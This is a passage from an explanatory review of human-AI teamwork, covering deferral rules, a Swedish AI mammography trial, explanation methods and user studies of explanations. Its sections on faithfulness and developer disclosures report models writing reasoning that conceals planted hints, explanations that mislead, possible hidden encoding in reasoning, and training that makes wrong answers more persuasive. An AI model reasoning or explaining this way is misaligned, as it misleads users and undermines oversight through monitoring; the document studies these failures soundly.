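In all these studies, the AI gives an opinion on the whole case and a person decides what to do with it. An alternative is to assign separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, but only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did this. Their average synergy was positive (*g* = 0.22), but three experiments are too few to distinguish that from no effect.

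The simplest way to divide the work is a *deferral* rule, under which the AI decides some cases and passes the others to a person. Suppose the AI from the opening example passes a person the 100 cases it is least sure about, of which it would have got 65 right, and gets 885 of the remaining 900 right. If the person gets 80 of their 100 right, the total is 965, compared with 950 for the AI alone. If they get only 60 right, the total falls to 945. As with overrides, the person still has to outperform the AI on the cases they decide, but a rule now selects those cases instead of the person's sense that something looks wrong.

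The selection works only if the AI tends to be uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. Those cases may also be hard for people, and there is no point in passing on a blurred scan that nobody can read. A good rule therefore takes account of the person's strengths as well as the AI's uncertainty. Campagner and colleagues credit Madras and colleagues with early work on training AI systems to defer to people. They also cite a proof by De Toni and colleagues that achieving synergy through deferral is computationally infeasible in general, so practical rules are approximations. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the chest X-ray experiment, has proposed a rule in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and radiologists read the rest, seeing the AI's prediction only when they are unsure.

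### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest test of dividing the work is a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in a breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. The researchers randomly assigned half of the women to a different procedure, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In this procedure, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

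The AI also advised the radiologists, who could see the risk score. For scores of 8 to 10, the system marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at after first reading the images without the marks. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they were told to call the woman back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The score determined how much human attention each examination received, but radiologists made the final decision in every case, so this was not a full deferral rule.

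Interim results from about 40,000 women in the AI group show how strongly the score concentrated the cancers:

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

These figures include only the cancers that radiologists found. A single radiologist who knew the score was low might have missed others, so the low numbers in the first row could not by themselves prove the procedure was safe.

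The full results address that worry. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and needed 44% fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard-reading group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which was its aim. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result in both groups.

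The trial shows that radiologists with AI can do better than radiologists without it while doing about half the work. It can't show synergy, because it had no group in which the AI worked alone. Another Swedish study tested an AI both alone and with a radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did, and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Adding the radiologist may have caught a few more cancers, but the margins of error overlap.

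It is also unclear which part of the Swedish procedure helped, since the trial tested the routing, the visible scores, the marks and the instruction about high-risk cases together. It took place at a single reading centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Sánchez notes that it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Overdiagnosis is a real possibility because some of the extra cancers had not spread beyond the place where they began (68 such cancers with the procedure, against 45 without it), and such cancers don't always progress. However, about half of that increase was in high-grade cancers, which are more dangerous.

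A stricter division of labour would let the AI clear the lowest-risk examinations alone. In the interim results, radiologists read about 5,000 examinations with risk scores of 1 to 7 for each cancer they found. Lång and colleagues still had a radiologist read every one of these examinations, partly because the legal and ethical status of AI reading alone was still uncertain.

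## What kinds of explanation are there, and do they describe what the system did?

In the Swedish screening trial, the AI marked suspicious areas on some mammograms. A mark shows a radiologist where to look, but not what the system responded to there. Researchers have developed many kinds of explanation for what a system responds to, though any of them can look convincing without being true. Some are calculated from the system's inputs and outputs, some come from its internal activity, and some are text that the system writes about itself.

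### Scores, maps and what-ifs

*Feature attribution* gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. One way to calculate the scores uses the *Shapley value*, which game theorists devised to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose a program estimates the risk that a mole is melanoma from its shape and colour. It gives 10% for a mole that is typical in both respects, 30% if only the shape is irregular, 20% if only the colour is uneven, and 70% if both are. A patient's mole has both. To divide the extra 60 points between the two features, the method adds them one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

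| | Shape adds | Colour adds |
|---|---|---|
| Shape first, then colour | 20 | 40 |
| Colour first, then shape | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The scores always add up to the difference they explain. But 30 of the 60 points appear only when both features are present, and the method splits those equally between the two. A patient who saw only the two averages couldn't tell this program from one that adds 35 points for shape and, separately, 25 for colour. With 20 features there are more than two quintillion possible orders, so SHAP, the best-known software for this, usually relies on approximations or shortcuts.

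Another popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the program's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights are the scores, and they describe the program's behaviour only near that one input. Simpler methods include masking one word at a time to see how much the output changes. All single-word scores can miss how words combine. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a fact-checking model for which "Rodney", "California" and "USA" might get the highest scores. These scores don't show that the model matched the Rodney in the claim to the Rodney in the evidence. Some methods therefore score pairs or groups of words.

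For images, software often displays the scores as a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. Many maps use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. A map like the one in Ventura and colleagues' melanoma study can show that the lesion mattered, but not whether its colour, border or texture did.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer. Software can find one by searching for the smallest such change. If the mole program refers anyone with a risk above 50%, then a regular shape would have been enough to prevent this patient's referral, and so would an even colour. Both explanations are true, and anyone can check them by running the program again, but a patient who hears only one won't learn that the other feature also mattered.

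*Concept-based explanations* use ideas people already have. To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, researchers show it striped images and random images, then look for a pattern of internal activity that separates the two. They then calculate how much the "zebra" score would rise if the activity shifted slightly towards the striped pattern. This method tests only concepts someone thought to try, although researchers have also extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero.

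### Written reasoning and internal activity

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose. A model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that text (its *chain of thought*) can therefore influence the answer. If a user asks for an explanation afterwards, the model generates it from the conversation so far. That explanation can't have influenced the answer, and it isn't guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer.

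A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from what it did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers led by Lindsey traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. Part of the activity worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", while other activity did addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the model's description left out the lookup table.

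Researchers have also built tools that turn a model's internal activity into words. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. A *sparse autoencoder* splits the activity at each point in a text into a small number of active features, each with a short label. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes the activity in free-form text. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. All three tools start from the model's internal activity rather than from what it wrote, but AI systems write the labels, descriptions and answers, which can be wrong.

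### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what caused the output. Faithfulness is separate from whether the explanation persuades or helps people, and from whether the output is correct. For example, an explanation can faithfully describe how a system reached a wrong answer.

An explanation has to be understandable to the user as well as faithful. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) points out that a model's raw weights, the numbers it learned in training, are perfectly faithful by one common definition, but nobody can understand the model by reading them. A useful explanation has to leave out most of the computation and still get the important causes right.

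Barez and colleagues set conditions for a model's written reasoning to count as faithful. In their example, a model is given a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm, and writes that the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is therefore 30 cm. Each step must matter to the answer. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the model wasn't using that step. The answer must also depend on the reasoning rather than on something else. If the prompt falsely hints that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies 32 without mentioning the hint, its written steps are not the real reason for its answer. The reasoning must also include every important cause of the answer.

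The fourth condition is soundness, meaning that the reasoning follows proper standards such as logic. This condition is debatable because, as Barez and colleagues accept, a model can reason badly, and an accurate account of bad reasoning would be faithful but unsound. Such an account would also be the most valuable kind of explanation for a user who wants to catch errors.

### Early tests

Researchers rarely know the true causes of an output, so they test explanations indirectly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map of what a trained network responds to should change if the network's learning is destroyed. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps. Maps from some methods, including plain gradients, changed clearly, but those from others, such as guided backpropagation, stayed much the same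 until many layers had been randomised. The maps that barely changed mostly traced the edges of objects, as a simple edge detector would, so they could outline a bird even when the network could no longer recognise one. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on what the network learned, not that it identifies the right causes.

The classic test of written reasoning is to plant a hint. Researchers ask a question with and without the hint, and if the answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues describe the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged example multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter when it was wrong, and wrote detailed justifications that didn't mention the pattern. Biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36%. In 2025,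 Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt and tested models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Hint tests have a clear right answer, but they cover one artificial situation. Zaman and Srivastava caution that these tests can overstate how unfaithful reasoning is. The tests can also make training methods look better than they are. Karvonen and colleagues describe one method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. The tests also become less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores bad hints gives researchers few failures to examine, even though it might still explain its other answers badly.

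### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

A third test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the system will do in a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a record, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other AI models then predicted the model's answer for a second record that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The second records came from real datasets, which avoided the medically inconsistent patients that artificial edits can create.

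The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has added 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33%. Across the 18 models and 7,000 pairs of records, the figure ranged from 11% to 36.5%. All the models' explanations contained information about how they made decisions, but even the best fell far short of the possible improvement. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

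Some explanations made predictions worse. The researchers called an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading it. This happened in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to do nothing and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. In general, though, misleading explanations were linked more to relevant features than to sensitive ones. When the task was to predict income, changing education or occupation raised the risk of a misleading explanation, while changing sex or race did not.

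These results support a moderate view of self-explanations, with some reservations. The predictors were AI models, which may use explanations differently from people, and the questions involved a short list of features. An explanation can also help someone predict an answer without describing its cause. For example, if two features usually change together, an explanation that names the wrong one can still lead to the right prediction.

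### Explaining everyday mistakes

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on everyday requests. They sampled 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and had an AI investigator look for surprising behaviour. The investigator then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what caused the behaviour.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code with a function that picks a random number. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code didn't treat them as a maximum and minimum. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returned numbers from 2 to 11. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error, so the names had caused most of the errors. This counterfactual explanation has unusually good evidence behind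 it, and a full investigation cost only $1 to $2.

The researchers then tested whether the three tools for reading internal activity helped predict such results. An AI predictor received the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if its frequency rose or fell by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15. None of the tools led to better predictions than the conversation alone, either for Gemma-3-27B or for a smaller Qwen model. This held for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

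The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The causal link appeared explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools have helped in earlier experiments, where researchers secretly trained a model to have an odd habit or keep a secret. There, noticing a concept unrelated to the conversation could be enough. But when a model misreads a variable name, the cause is already visible among many other possible causes.

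This is a reason not to rely on current tools to explain ordinary errors, but it doesn't show that internal activity is uninformative. The predictors could read the activity but not alter it, because altering it would have been close to running the experiment. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without trying the edit, so it is unclear how well any tool could have done.

The two teams reached different conclusions about whether a model has information about itself that other models lack. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and trained each on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other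 did. Both results could hold if a model's explanations reflect habits that another model can't predict at first but can learn to predict from enough examples. A user could then get much of the same information by watching how the system behaves.

### When the written reasoning matters

A model's written reasoning can help cause its answer, but not every sentence does. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer immediately. The models' confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and barely changed afterwards. The jump came after 13–23% of the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model and after 43–68% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Phrases that suggested doubt or double-checking often appeared after the jump, but they had little or no effect on the answer.

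The researchers also corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because when they changed the earlier numbers they also removed the later text, where the model might have corrected the error. Still, a reader who is reassured by the double-checking at the end of a model's reasoning may be relying on text that had no effect on the answer.

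It is hard to tell from a model's written reasoning which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured a step's importance by having a model finish the problem many times from just before and just after the step. In one geometry problem, the model's remark that it might have made an error in the setup didn't affect its chance of reaching its final answer. Its later remark that the error might be in the coordinates of point A raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read the reasoning identified important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible.

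A model's written reasoning is more likely to affect its answer when the problem is hard. In Du and colleagues' experiments, nearly all responses to the hardest problems contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, while fewer responses to easy problems did. They also cite work by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A model that can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate results has to include some of the steps it actually uses.

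Problems that are hard for a person may be easy for a system that outperforms them. A diagnosis that puzzles a doctor, for example, may take the model very little reasoning. In such cases, the doctor most needs an explanation where the model's written reasoning has the least to do with its answer. In Du and colleagues' experiments, larger models more often had a good chance of reaching the right answer from the start, whatever they went on to write. This shows that individual steps mattered less in larger models, but because the models still wrote out some reasoning each time, it doesn't show that they could have done without it.

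Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning isn't enough to explain an answer without further checks. They examined 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% relied on it as an account of how a model works, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. These figures are approximate because an AI model classified the papers from excerpts. Barez and colleagues still recommend using written reasoning to communicate with people and to monitor models.

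*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) argues that most practical purposes don't require faithfulness, only *monitorability*, the degree to which an observer can detect particular properties of a model's behaviour. This is persuasive for a developer looking for misconduct across thousands of conversations, because even an incomplete signal catches some of it. It is less reassuring for a patient with one diagnosis, because the reasoning may leave out the cause that makes the diagnosis wrong.

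### What developers disclose

In September 2025, Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Developers have published more since then, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a full set of faithfulness tests.

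A full set of tests for a model's written reasoning would have to cover three kinds of failure. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Planted hints can reveal this. It may need the extra computation that writing provides, although the words don't reflect that computation. Researchers look for this by altering or removing parts of the reasoning. Or it may hide information in its choice of words, in which case paraphrasing the reasoning while keeping its apparent meaning should make the model perform worse. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report all three kinds of test, before and after the later stages of training.

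According to their review, Anthropic reports scores for unfaithful reasoning from an automated audit, which still finds some, but less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate research but doesn't systematically include tests of it in its safety reports. It describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as legible and informative, though harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

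The most detailed disclosure is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI had a second model read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced it. This worked less well than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and more often wrote almost none. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning, but not in every test. In one test about health questions and patients' opinions, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. A doctor who mentions her own suspicion when asking for advice could therefore mistake agreement for an independent second opinion.

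In the same health test, however, Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Final answers can therefore come to reveal more about what caused them while the reasoning behind them reveals less, and a developer that tests only one may miss a shift in the other.

Outsiders can't easily check most of these results, because the results come from developers' own tests and checking them usually requires access to a model's full reasoning. Developers have reasons to restrict that access, since competitors could train their own models on the reasoning and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman propose giving qualified outsiders access, as some developers did when they shared raw reasoning with the evaluation group METR for a pilot risk assessment in early 2026.

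## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

An explanation can help a user decide whether to accept an AI's answer if explanations for wrong answers look different to that user from explanations for right ones. To test this, researchers give some people the AI's answer alone and others the answer with an explanation, then compare how often each group accepts correct and incorrect answers.

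### More agreement, right or wrong

In early experiments, people who received explanations made more accurate decisions, but that doesn't necessarily mean the explanations helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that in the studies it lists, the AI was more accurate than the people using it. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time. Explanations could have produced much of that improvement just by persuading people to agree with the AI more often.

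They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered the law school admission test (LSAT) questions mentioned earlier. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or a telling phrase. For the LSAT, it was a short argument written by a person.

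People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the interface also highlighted the words behind the answer. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show.

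Book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's errors were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these errors and learned to rely on the AI less. People using an AI that outperforms them would rarely see such obvious errors.

The researchers also tried an explanation that supported the runner-up answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with the AI's uncertain answers, but they weren't significantly more accurate, perhaps because they still had to find a better answer once they doubted the AI's.

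### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that such disappointing results arise because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from getting it right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, as it might with a short review, people have little reason to use it. Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking easy.

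In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and only one connected to the start. The AI picked the right exit 80% of the time, which was close to people's own accuracy. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, people accepted wrong answers about as often with the highlighted route as without it. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, they accepted fewer wrong answers with the route and were more accurate overall. People who received the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on) accepted wrong answers as often as people who had no explanation. The list contains the same information as the highlighted route but takes much more effort to check. When the highlighting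 turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each maze they solved correctly earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, they could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

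These experiments show that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but every wrong answer came with an explanation that visibly proved it wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems don't provide explanations this good, and that people might behave differently when the stakes are higher than in a maze game.

### What makes an answer checkable

A patient person can always check the answer to a maze, though the effort varies. In many other tasks, no amount of time spent on the explanation would reveal whether the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore proposes a more general condition, that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The paper compares a good explanation to a puzzle solution that can take a very long time to find but is quick to check, such as a way to colour a network with three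 colours so that no two connected points match.

Whether people can verify an answer depends on the task and their own knowledge as well as the type of explanation. Suppose an AI gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that confirms it. The reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. But if the AI labels a film review positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. People also need some knowledge of the task. A highlighted area on a scan is of little use to someone who doesn't know what a tumour looks like.

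Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from published experiments. In 21 of them, people with explanations did not achieve synergy. In three, they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence. In the remaining five, which involved mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks, people with explanations achieved synergy. These were also the only results for which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation made it possible to verify the AI's answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published.

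An explanation can also let people check only part of an answer. If a route crosses a wall, that route fails, but the maze may still have a solution. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid route to one exit isn't enough, and the person would need to see the shortest route to each. A doctor has the same problem when an AI gives good reasons for one diagnosis but doesn't discuss the alternatives.

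When people can check answers perfectly, the benefit is easy to calculate. They accept the AI's answer whenever it is right and otherwise use their own. If the AI's accuracy is *m* and the person's accuracy on the remaining cases is *p*, together they are right in this share of cases:

*m* + (1 − *m*)*p*

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. By the same calculation, a person who is right 60% of the time could reach 98% with an AI that is right 95% of the time.

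Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation should help people check the answer, and that this matters more than whether it is faithful to how the system reached the answer. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. The justification doesn't describe how they got there, but it can still show that the answer is right. A faithful explanation, such as a model's raw weights, may not help people check an answer. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to learn over time how a system behaves.

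### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which written explanations worked well in one task but not in another. In the first experiment, 27 master's students were given visual puzzles and had to find the missing panel in a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the influential parts of the image. They could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation did not raise it further (48.8%). Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

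In a second study, 100 students, split into five groups of 20, each tried to solve ten hard puzzles. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students working alone were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups with AI help were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The groups seemed to differ more in how they handled the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, students with written explanations found the right answer in 16.2% of cases (about 13 of 80), while students who instead saw the probability that the AI gave to each possible answer did so in 37.5% (30 of 80). But the students who saw probabilities also followed the AI less often when it was right (75.8% against 84.2%), which offset much of their advantage.

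These figures are suggestive at best. A test across all four groups with AI help gave *p* = .055, just above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance. The two groups also used different AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while a network trained on these puzzles supplied the probabilities, so one system's mistakes may simply have been easier to notice than the other's.

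The third study used LSAT questions and gave a very different result. Eighty students, again 20 to a group, answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers again chose questions so that the AI was right on six.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Recovered from errors | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
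| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who had the AI's explanations accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its errors. They were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. The study had no group working without the AI, so it can't formally establish synergy.

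One likely reason for the difference is that students can check an LSAT explanation against the passage. If the AI writes that an argument confuses a cause with a coincidence, the student can reread the argument to see whether it does. With a visual puzzle, the student has to translate the words back into shapes and positions, much like the people who received written directions through a maze. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but caution that the studies also differed in their AI systems, explanations and probabilities. On the LSAT questions, for example, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so its probabilities would have been a poor guide.

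The LSAT result also complicates Fok and Weld's theory. They classified the LSAT explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as impossible to verify. Those explanations were one- or two-sentence arguments, which people had written even for the wrong options. A different explanation of the same kind of question may be much easier to check.

Cohen and colleagues have become more cautious. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), they originally called their paper "The Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. They revised it in August 2026 and now conclude that no single form of support was consistently best. Their three studies of university students, with 20 to a group in the main comparisons, could not support a much stronger conclusion.

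### Persuasive explanations

Developers can make a language model's argument for an answer as forceful as they want. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether this forcefulness affects people's decisions. They asked 320 people to predict, from a short table of facts, either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

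Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected persuasive explanations to reduce it. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. The increase was smaller with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. An exploratory analysis suggested that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, even though the timer started only once the whole text had appeared.

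In these tasks, no explanation could prove the answer. Two students with the same study habits and family background may get different results. An explanation can show that a student has never failed a class, but the reader could already see that in the table.

Explanations can also make errors harder to spot when the answer can in principle be checked. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether AI answers to competition mathematics problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's working. With so few students, the difference may be due to chance, but the working clearly gave them no large advantage. The working helped AI models much more when they had to judge without reasoning first, raising their accuracy from 55% to 85%. The students could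 already solve many of the problems, so they had less to gain.

Zhu and colleagues then used AI judges to compare seven models on five sets of questions. Their measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge that accepts every answer scores 50%, however accurate the model is. The judges tended to do worse with the more accurate models, mainly because those models' wrong answers were harder to recognise. Training may contribute to this difficulty. In one small model, training on people's preferences between responses made the justifications for wrong arithmetic answers more convincing. Before this training, reading the justifications helped judges catch 72% of the errors they had missed when they saw only the answer. After it, they caught 60%.

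If people react in the same way, a user of a better system will see fewer errors, but each error will come with a more convincing argument. The judges did better when given new information, such as inconsistencies with the model's other attempts at the same problem or the results of an outside fact-check. Rewriting the justifications in a different style did not help.

### Pointing to the evidence

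An explanation can also point people to evidence they can check themselves. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim. Sixty-four per cent opened both every time, and only three people never opened any. Explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, and participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

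Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied experts in a more natural setting by organising trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Even someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have scored only 77.6%.

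Players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one round, one AI agreed with the players' answer with 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second AI's explanation because it cited the text of the question, and they switched to that AI's answer, which was correct.

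Explanations that showed an understanding of the question and reasoned coherently were more likely to be correct, but players' choices were more closely related to superficial features, such as whether the explanation included quotations or repeated the question's wording. Of the leading features, only grounding in evidence predicted both correctness and the players' choices.

This study can't show that the explanations caused better decisions, because an AI may cite clues more often when the question is easier. Explanations also seem to have had little influence overall. Gor and colleagues coded the players' reasons for revising their answers, and attributed 54.8% of decisions to agreement between the AIs and only 4.4% to an explanation.

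Cited evidence doesn't protect people from wrong answers if they don't read it. In the trial of 46 physicians described earlier, supporting citations made the doctors more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations from a language model. A doctor may have to find and read a medical paper to check a recommendation, which takes much longer than the few seconds a trivia player needs to compare a quotation with the question.

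### Tests with clinicians

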